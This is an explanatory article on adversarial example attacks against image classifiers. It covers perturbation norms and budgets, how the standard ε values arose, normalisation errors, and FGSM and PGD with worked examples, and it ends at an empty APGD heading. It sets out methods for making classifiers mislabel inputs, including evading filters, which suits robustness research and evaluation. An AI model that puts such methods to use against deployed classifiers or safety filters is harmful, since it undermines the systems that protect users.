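# Adversarial example attacks on classifiers: how perturbation budgets and search strategies are chosen

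## What a perturbation budget is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. In a typical case, an image classifier applies the label "ostrich" to a photograph that any human viewer would still recognize as a truck. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ, and the perturbation budget is the largest perturbation that an attack may use. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the truck with a picture of an ostrich, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

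Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first ones to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear text filters by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. Today's gradient-based attacks go back to two groups. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label and, by Biggio and Roli's account, expected to see the objects or their backgrounds visibly transformed. The changes were almost imperceptible, and Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images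 "adversarial examples".

Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the size of the perturbation and searched within it for the one that most misled the classifier, while Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification. Attacks still take one of these two approaches.

### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier receives a 32×32 colour image as a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of the 1,024 pixels. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most work on attacks divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so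 an attack can work on the logits directly.

The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 1.2. If the margin is below zero, the classifier assigns the wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

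The gradient of the margin gives, for every input value, how fast the margin would rise if that value rose slightly, so an attacker who has it knows which way to push each value. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be scores or only a label. Biggio and colleagues considered an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of classifier but not its parameters, trains a substitute on similar data, and attacks the substitute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also includes the attacker's knowledge in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) points out that real attackers more often have black-box access. Researchers still usually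 test defences with white-box attacks because these are the stronger threat.

### Four measures of size

A budget needs a unit, and the right unit depends on the application. Biggio and colleagues wanted it to reflect the attacker's effort or cost: a spammer can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning, so a spam budget might be a number of words. For images, nearly all attacks use one of four norms to measure δ:

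- ℓ0 is the number of values that change, by whatever amount. (Strictly it is a count and not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A budget in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is usually written ε, and an ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of pixels or features changed, is usually written k. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) notes that the norms favour increasingly dense perturbations from ℓ0 through ℓ1 and ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Attacks under ℓ0 are called sparse because they change few pixels or features, though they can change each by any amount. A sparse attack has to find both the set of pixels or features to change, called its support, and their new values. None of the four norms measures human perception exactly, as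 Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which uses three of them.

The perturbed input must also satisfy a box constraint, which keeps every value of x + δ between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. Biggio and Roli show that such limits can also stop an attack from changing a background pixel, if both the lower and upper limits are set to the pixel's present value. Setting only the lower limit this way lets the attacker raise a feature but not lower it. This restriction applies to attacks on some malware detectors, because adding unused code to a program is safe but removing working code is not. Stored images also need whole-number brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner ignore this requirement during the search and round at the end. Where rounding weakens a very small perturbation, they repair it by adjusting one value at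 a time.

### A classifier that can be solved by hand

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and four inputs, whose margin is

m(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.8.

With all four inputs at 0.5 the weighted sum is 4 and the margin is 1.2. An attack has to bring the sum down by 1.2. (At exactly 1.2 the two classes tie, so a real attack goes a hair further.)

Under an ℓ∞ budget, every value may move by up to ε, regardless of how far the others move, so all four should go down by the full ε. This lowers the margin by ε(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 8ε, so the smallest successful change is 1.2/8 = 0.15. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the general rule that the most damaging perturbation of a linear model within an ℓ∞ limit depends only on the sign of each weight. Lecture notes from MIT give the same result as a shift of ε times the sum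 of the absolute weights.

In ℓ2, the sizes of the weights do matter. The shortest path to a label change is a straight line from the input to the plane where the margin is zero, parallel to the weight vector. Purdue University's *Min-Distance Attacks* finds the length of this line with the formula for the distance between a point and a plane, which here gives 1.2/√(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 1.2/√22, or about 0.256. The first weight makes up half of the weights' total size, so half of the total change goes to the first coordinate.

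An ℓ1 budget counts a unit of change the same in every feature, so the smallest perturbation that flips the label changes only the first feature, where each unit reduces the margin most. The change needed is 1.2/4 = 0.3. This perturbation is also the smallest in ℓ0, since it changes one feature. Because of the box constraint, no other feature can flip the label alone. Lowering the second feature from 0.5 to 0 removes only 1.0 from the margin, and lowering the third or fourth to 0 removes only 0.5. A successful attack that leaves the first feature unchanged must therefore change at least two others.

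| Smallest in | Perturbation δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.218, −0.109, −0.055, −0.055) | 4 | 0.44 | 0.256 | 0.218 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ0 | (−0.30, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a single formula for the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches a linear classifier's decision boundary, which is the margin divided by a norm of the weights. The formula uses the ℓ1 norm of the weights for ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations, and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute weight) for ℓ1 perturbations.

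The effect of a perturbation depends mostly on its direction. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four inputs up or down by 0.15, only one eliminates the margin, and the average change in the margin across all sixteen is zero. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same effect on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

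The effect of a given ε also grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a linear model's score can shift by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. In the example, the shift is 0.15 × 2 × 4 = 1.2. With 3,072 inputs and the same average weight, an ε of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, would be enough to overcome the same margin.

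### Two ways to pose the problem

A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation within a limit set in advance. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Both keep the box constraint, and otherwise they exchange the objective and the limit:

| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | m(x + δ) | ‖δ‖ₚ |
| Subject to | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | m(x + δ) < 0 |
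| And | x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ | x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ |

On the linear classifier, a fixed-budget attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 reduces the margin to 0.4 and fails. With a limit of 0.2, it reduces the margin to −0.4 and succeeds. A minimum-norm attack doesn't need a preset ε. It finds that the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is 0.15, so a fixed-budget attack can succeed only with a limit above that size.

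An attacker with a fixed budget only cares whether the label is wrong. That is a yes-or-no quantity, so it has no useful slope for an attack to follow. Antoniou and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to optimise a smoother surrogate loss. The margin is one such loss, and another is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

Researchers disagree about which problem is the right one. Biggio and colleagues argued that a sample that only just crosses the boundary is a poor attack, because the defender can stop it by moving the decision threshold slightly. If the defender of the linear classifier adds 0.1 to the margin, the perturbation of 0.15 fails, but the perturbation of 0.2 still leaves the margin at −0.3. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Their argument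 is good for judging security, since an attacker who may change an input by 0.2 has no reason to stop at 0.15. They accept, though, that the smallest perturbation is a suitable measure of how sensitive a model is.

The standard way for a fixed-budget attack to stay within its limit while searching is projection, which moves a perturbation that exceeds the budget to the nearest one within it. For ℓ∞, projection caps the size of each change at ε. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε, and for ℓ0, it keeps the k largest changes and sets the rest to zero. (The box constraint can complicate each of these.) Projection doesn't take the margin into account, so it can undo a successful attack, and an attack has to keep searching after it projects. For example, the best ℓ2 perturbation in the table changes the first feature by 0.218. Projecting it onto an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 reduces only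 that change, but this raises the margin back to about 0.27, even though another perturbation within the same budget can bring it to zero.

### Why deep networks need a search

The linear example has a formula because its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every input. In a deep network the gradient changes from one input to the next, so it is a reliable guide only near the input where the attacker computed it.

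Even one bend in the classifier can make the ℓ2 formula miss the smallest change that works. Suppose the weight of the first feature is 4 while the feature is above 0.4 and 1 below that, which a network can produce with a single unit that switches off. At the starting point, the margin is still 1.2 and the gradient is still (4, 2, 1, 1), so the formula again gives a step of length 0.256. But this step takes the first feature past the bend and leaves a margin of about 0.35. DeepFool then computes a new gradient at the new point, applies the formula again, and repeats until the label changes. Here the label changes after the second step, when the total change has a length of about 0.372. The smallest change that works has length 0.340. DeepFool's is about 9% longer because its first step moved the first feature too far, as if the weight would stay at 4.

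A real network has many such bends. Szegedy and colleagues called finding the exact minimum perturbation "a hard problem" and settled for an approximation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say their method does not guarantee the optimum. Fixed-budget searches can also fail, as Biggio and colleagues showed with descent paths that stopped in flat regions, where the gradient no longer gave a useful direction, before reaching the other class. So when an attack on a deep network fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed it.

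Gradient masking makes the second explanation more likely. It occurs when gradients are uninformative or misleading, so that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. It can arise by accident, since cross-entropy, for instance, has a zero gradient wherever the classifier gives all of its probability to the true class. It can also make a defence look much better than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later designed attacks that succeeded against it on every image they tried.

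Adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, has worked better. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to reduce a digit classifier's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% on examples generated by their own one-step attack. That figure applies only to this attack, which takes little compute, and a stronger search could well have found more errors.

### Counting successes and costs

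Attack success rate is the share of inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial example within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those. Robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 67% if it covers only the 90 images the model originally got right, and 70% if it also counts the ten original mistakes as successes with a perturbation of size zero, as Cinà and colleagues in effect do in *AttackBench*.

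For minimum-norm attacks, researchers more often report the median perturbation size, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack may do well at one ε and poorly at another, and prefer to plot robust accuracy against ε. A minimum-norm attack gives this curve from one run over the test set, while a fixed-budget attack generally needs a run for each point.

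An attack's computation is measured in forward passes, which evaluate the model, and backward passes, which compute its gradient. A simple gradient attack uses one of each per step, so 100 steps take 200 passes. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack needs a single gradient, whereas Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 trial settings when comparing versions of their method. A query budget is the largest number of model evaluations that an attack may use. *AttackBench* counts both kinds of pass towards this budget, though black-box attacks use only forward passes.

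### Converting between norms

Published budgets use different norms, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. If a perturbation changes k values, each by at most ε, its ℓ1 norm is at most kε and its ℓ2 norm is at most ε√k.

A common ℓ∞ budget for 32×32 colour images is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. An attack may change all 3,072 values by this amount, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A sparse attack that may change only 20 pixels can have a much larger ℓ2 length. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, though some other attacks count each colour value separately. By the per-pixel count, 20 pixels means up to 60 values, and if each moves the full distance between 0 and 1, the ℓ2 length is √60 ≈ 7.75. Few images allow that much. If all 60 values start at mid-grey, each can move by only 0.5, which halves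 the maximum length to 3.87.

The 20-pixel budget is therefore more than four times as large as the 8/255 budget in Euclidean length. The 8/255 budget is larger in ℓ1, because it allows a total change of about 96 when spread over the whole image, while the 20 pixels allow at most 60.

These figures are upper limits, so they give a guarantee in only one direction. A model that withstood every ℓ2 perturbation up to 1.74 would also withstand every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255, because none of those has an ℓ2 length above 1.74. A model that withstands the ℓ∞ perturbations may still fail against the ℓ2 ones, since an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 also lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73. To ensure that no value changes by more than 8/255, the ℓ2 budget would also have to be 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 55 times smaller than 1.74.

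## How the standard budget values were chosen

Most ℓ∞ attacks on small images use a budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for colour photographs. Both values became standard after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used them in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper on adversarial training. They used 28×28 greyscale digits from MNIST and 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10. They wrote the MNIST budget as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 budget as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On the 0 to 255 scale, the MNIST budget is about 76, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget.

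Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity" between images, and adopted the ℓ∞ limit from earlier work as a natural way to do this. They did not explain why they chose 0.3 and 8. The only upper limit they pointed out is much higher. An attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which defeats any classifier.

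MNIST can tolerate a large budget because most of its pixels are close to black or white. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, and a classifier that treats everything below 0.5 as black would still recover the original digit. Photographs are full of intermediate shades, so this thresholding doesn't work on them. The results of Mądry and colleagues reflect this difference. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy at 0.3, while their photograph classifier fell to 45.8% at 8/255.

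A follow-up experiment suggests that 0.3 is also close to the largest budget at which their training method works. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the digit classifier at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Training failed above 0.3, where the distortion is plainly visible.

The two values then spread with the models. Mądry and colleagues released both networks and invited other researchers to attack them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) reports that testing new attacks on these networks became common practice. A new attack could be compared with older ones only at the same ε. Many researchers now give no reason for their choice beyond precedent. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 on five of its six datasets because it is "similar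 to all previous works". *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi et al., 2026) uses the same value, without explanation, for all five of its attacks that need a budget.

### Budgets for ImageNet, ℓ2 and ℓ1

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their robust accuracy. It uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. The tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software use the same two values for CIFAR-10, and their ImageNet example also uses 4/255.

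Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier papers. They write that the thresholds are meant to keep the true label the same for every image within the budget. This is a good reason to keep a budget small, but it doesn't determine an exact value, because if changes of up to 8/255 never alter the true label, changes of up to 7/255 don't either.

The usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, though RobustBench's original leaderboards do not cover ℓ1. Maini, Wong and Kolter used it in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), training one network to withstand perturbations of up to 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

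The budgets are easier to compare as brightness levels out of 255. The table shows how much change each budget allows when an attack spreads the change evenly over the image and when it concentrates the change on as few values as possible.

| Images | Budget | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 in ℓ∞ | 76 levels per value | no gain |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 8 levels per value | no gain |
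| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 2.3 levels per value | one value by 127 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 in ℓ1 | 1 level per value | 12 values by the full 255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 4 levels per value | no gain |

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are much stricter than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for an attack that changes the whole image, and much looser for one that changes only a few values.

The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but it applies to 49 times as many colour values (150,528 per image at the usual input size of 224×224 pixels). Changing all of them by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in linear models many small changes can add up to a large change in the score, so a lower ε is reasonable for larger images.

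RobustBench does not apply this reasoning within ImageNet. It tests all the models at ε = 4/255, although some take larger inputs than others. Croce and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an ℓ∞ limit constrains each input value separately, and they treat resolution as a design choice, like the network's architecture. They acknowledge that the attacks' search spaces are then "not fully comparable". For example, doubling the height and width of the input doubles the maximum ℓ2 length of a perturbation at the same ε.

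### Pixel limits for sparse attacks

Sparse attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models commonly use a limit of k = 20, and those on ImageNet models use 20, 50 or 100. These round numbers represent very different shares of an image, and the share also depends on whether k counts pixels or single colour values, often called channels.

| Images | k | Share of the image if k counts pixels | Share if k counts channels |
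|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 20 | 1.95% | 0.65% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.013% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 50 | 0.10% | 0.033% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 100 | 0.20% | 0.066% |

Even the largest of these ImageNet limits allows changes to only about a tenth as large a fraction of the image as 20 pixels does on CIFAR-10. Matching that fraction on ImageNet would take 980 pixels.

Whether a limit counts pixels or channels can change which attack looks stronger. In a colour image, a 20-pixel limit lets an attack change up to 60 channels, but they must be grouped in threes, one group per pixel. Any perturbation within a 20-channel limit is also within a 20-pixel limit, and any perturbation within a 20-pixel limit is also within a 60-channel limit, so a perfect search would do at least as well with each looser limit. If one paper reports a higher success rate for 20 pixels than another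 reports for 20 channels, the difference may come entirely from the larger allowance. Comparing 20 pixels with 60 channels isn't fair either, because the 60 channels can be spread over 60 different pixels. On greyscale images the two limits are the same, since each pixel has one value.

### When researchers use other values

Some researchers change the default because it does not suit their images. Teymourian and colleagues lowered ε to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, which contains 28×28 greyscale images of kidney cells. They wanted the perturbations to remain imperceptible and were concerned that larger ones might change an image's true label. They kept 8/255 for colour tissue images of the same size and for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, although RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet. Their robust accuracy of 18.56% on that subset is not comparable with RobustBench's ImageNet results because both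 the budget and the number of classes differ.

Others test a range of budgets. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks on four sets of medical images at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, a range they describe as running from nearly imperceptible to clearly visible. The success rate of white-box attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, and when the attacker generated the perturbations on a different network, it rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is largely independent of perturbation size.

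A simpler explanation is that many of the networks' answers were probably wrong before the attack. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and Curl and colleagues ran them on the medical images without further training, so the networks had no sound basis for telling one tissue type or retinal disease from another. Their success rate is the share of images misclassified after perturbation, so those errors would count as successes at every budget. The result is therefore weak evidence about how ε affects a working medical classifier.

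### Budgets on normalised inputs

Curl and colleagues do not specify whether the budgets in this experiment apply before or after preprocessing, which is a common ambiguity. For many networks, a preprocessing step takes pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean μ, and divides by a standard deviation σ. Curl and colleagues used 0.5 for both, which stretches the inputs to a range from −1 to 1. If their budgets apply after this step, a stated budget of 8/255 permits a change of only 4/255 in the image.

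The error grows as σ shrinks. With a σ of 0.25, an attack that applies 8/255 to the normalised input changes the raw pixels by at most 2/255, and the model looks far more robust than it is. If σ also differs between the red, green and blue channels, a single budget on the normalised scale gives each colour a different raw budget. Limits in ℓ0 are unaffected, since rescaling a value does not affect whether it has changed.

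Ma (2026) handles the conversion correctly in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, a study of networks that predict the next day's gold price movement from chart images. Ma defines the budget on raw pixels and divides both ε and the attack's step size by σ before running the attack on normalised inputs. The box constraint also needs converting, from [0, 1] to [(0 − μ)/σ, (1 − μ)/σ]. If the limits stayed at 0 and 1, the attack would raise every value below the mean to the mean, which is 0 in normalised units, and could exceed its budget many times over.

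A simpler solution is to build the normalisation into the model as its first layer, so that the attack handles only raw pixels. Measuring the finished perturbation also helps. In the example provided with Croce and colleagues' software, the attack prints a largest change of 0.03137 (8/255) and pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

### One fixed value or a curve

Even a correctly applied budget can be criticized as arbitrary. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers are rarely bound by such a small limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or photograph it again. Each can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, and the picture still serves its purpose.

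Croce and colleagues concede much of this. They call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in a deployed system. They consider such attacks realistic where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, but say that attacks in the physical world are usually more complicated. Ma likewise presents the chart attacks as a stress test of the networks, since a trader can't alter the pixels of someone else's chart.

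A fixed budget is useful because it makes defences comparable. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues found it often unclear which defences worked. They cite criticisms of an earlier benchmark for using excessively large perturbations and for testing models under different limits from those used in training. When the budget and the attack are fixed, progress is easy to follow. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66.56% in their 2021 rankings and is 73.71% in the tables that now accompany their software. The comparison would be equally valid at 7/255 or 9/255 if everyone used the same value.

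Testing at one fixed budget can still miss how a model behaves at smaller or larger ones. Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for their own networks and saw the digit classifier's accuracy drop sharply just after 0.3, the budget used in training. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that the same defence holds up to 0.3 and breaks down above 0.4.

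Testing at smaller budgets can also reveal weaknesses. Teymourian and colleagues studied a network trained with one-step attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy against one-step attacks stayed high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes without becoming robust to the smaller ones in between. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing adversarial examples. The one-step attack misses them because it always moves by the full ε.

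Accuracy at large budgets provides another check. At a budget above 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can get at most about 10% right. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only one-step attacks.

Plotting accuracy against perturbation budget is a reasonable compromise, since it includes the standard budget without making the whole evaluation depend on it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses these curves as a main measure in its comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also plots accuracy against attack strength, which for iterative attacks means the number of steps. The two plots distinguish a model that resists large perturbations from one that only takes longer to attack.

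The researcher still has to choose a range of budgets. Undefended networks often fail at budgets well below the standard ones, so Ma tested 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 0.75/255 and 1/255, and found that accuracy fell sharply even there. Most of these budgets are smaller than one brightness level, so an ordinary image file could not store the perturbations exactly. If two models' curves cross, neither model is better at every budget, and ranking them requires a summary score or an agreed value of ε. Mądry and colleagues marked their training budget on each ℓ∞ curve with a dashed line, so a reader can find the accuracy at the standard budget and see how quickly it falls at larger ones.

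## Searching with gradients inside a fixed budget

The simplest fixed-budget attack computes one gradient, at the original input, and uses the whole budget in a single step. Later attacks take smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one, which lets them correct their direction. They also require rules for choosing the step size, the starting point and the loss.

### One full step

Goodfellow and colleagues named their one-step attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes

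x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse, such as cross-entropy or the negative of the margin. Each value rises by ε if raising it increases the loss, and falls by ε if lowering it does. The attack then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is the optimal ℓ∞ attack on a two-class linear model like this one, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, FGSM relies on the gradient changing little over the whole step. Carlini and Wagner note that it is designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation.

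A small change to the linear classifier used earlier makes FGSM fail. Suppose the weight of the first feature is still 4 when the feature is above 0.4, but −4 below that, so lowering it further raises the margin again. All four features start at 0.5, the margin starts at 1.2, and the budget is 0.25. FGSM lowers every feature to 0.25. The last three features take 1.0 off the margin, but the first goes past 0.4 and adds a net 0.2, leaving a margin of 0.4. Stopping the first feature at 0.4 would have brought the margin down to −0.2.

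Real networks show signs of the same problem. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attack halved the network's accuracy at a budget of 2/255, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32/255. The extra budget moved each image further in a direction that was reliable only near the original image.

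FGSM is also a poor test of networks trained with it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under a stronger set of attacks. Teymourian and colleagues describe how accuracy under FGSM can even rise above accuracy on unaltered images in this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting.

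### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues also introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step α and projects after each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here Π is the projection onto the budget, which also clips values to the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step. For a budget of ε levels, they ran 1.25ε or ε + 4 steps, whichever was fewer. A budget of eight levels therefore gives ten steps, and a value can reach its limit in eight of them.

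Mądry and colleagues identified this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from a random point within the budget. The name PGD now covers versions for other norms as well. With g for the gradient of the loss, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions are:

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | α · sign(g) | α · g / ‖g‖₂ |
| Projection of δ | cap every change at ±ε | if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ |

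Both steps use the gradient's direction and ignore its length. Otherwise the attack would move very slowly wherever the loss is nearly flat, which is common around images that the network classifies confidently.

On the bent classifier, FGSM failed, but repeated ℓ∞ steps of 0.04 from the original input succeed. The third step lowers the first feature to 0.38, just past the bend. The gradient has the opposite sign there, so the fourth step raises the feature to 0.42, and after that the feature alternates between these two values. The other three features keep falling, and the margin drops below zero at the sixth step. The seventh step would take those three features to 0.22, but projection keeps them at 0.25, and the final margin is −0.12.

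Taking more gradient steps can make an attack much stronger on real networks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

### Why the step size depends on the budget

In T steps of size α, a value can move by at most Tα, so the attack can't use its whole budget if Tα is less than ε. On the bent classifier, ten steps of 0.01 lower each feature by only 0.1 and leave the margin at 0.4. Steps that are too large also fail. With α = 0.25, the first feature alternates between 0.5 and 0.25, and the margin never falls below 0.2, however many steps the attack takes.

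A fixed α is therefore a bad choice for an experiment that covers several budgets. A step of 2/255 suits a budget of 8/255, but ten steps of that size cover less than two thirds of a budget of 32/255, and one step overshoots a budget of 1/255. The usual solution is to make α a fraction of ε. With α = ε/4, a value can go from the original to its limit in four steps, or from one limit to the other in eight. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses this fraction with 20 steps and describes it as common practice. The loss in its experiments levelled off before the last step.

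*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, found that PGD was weaker than single-step FGSM at the conventional step size of 0.01. PGD became stronger as the steps grew, and overtook FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper attributes this to the way its tabular data are normalised, but small steps can leave part of the budget unused on any kind of data. The paper recommends setting the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps. This is the smallest step size that can use the full budget, and a value reaches its limit only if every step pushes it in the same direction.

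### What random starts add

A gradient search climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one within the budget. Running the search from several random starting points may find others. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value before the first step. An image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

To see how much the local maxima of the loss differ, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random ones, but their final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD does.

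Restarts still helped against their MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The last column counts forward and backward passes together.

| Attack | Random starts | Accuracy | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 95.6% | 2 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% | 80 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% | 200 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% | 1,600 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% | 4,000 |

The narrow range of losses is consistent with this, since a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label of an image near the decision boundary. But going from one start to 20, with 100 steps each, takes 3,800 more passes per image to lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

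Restarts matter less when the aim is only to compare models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests with three random starts per input. Success rates rose, but the networks that had been more vulnerable were still more vulnerable. Random starts can also lack variety, because different starting images may produce nearly the same logits. Antoniou and colleagues describe a remedy that uses the first few steps to push the logits in a random direction.

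### APGD and its shrinking steps

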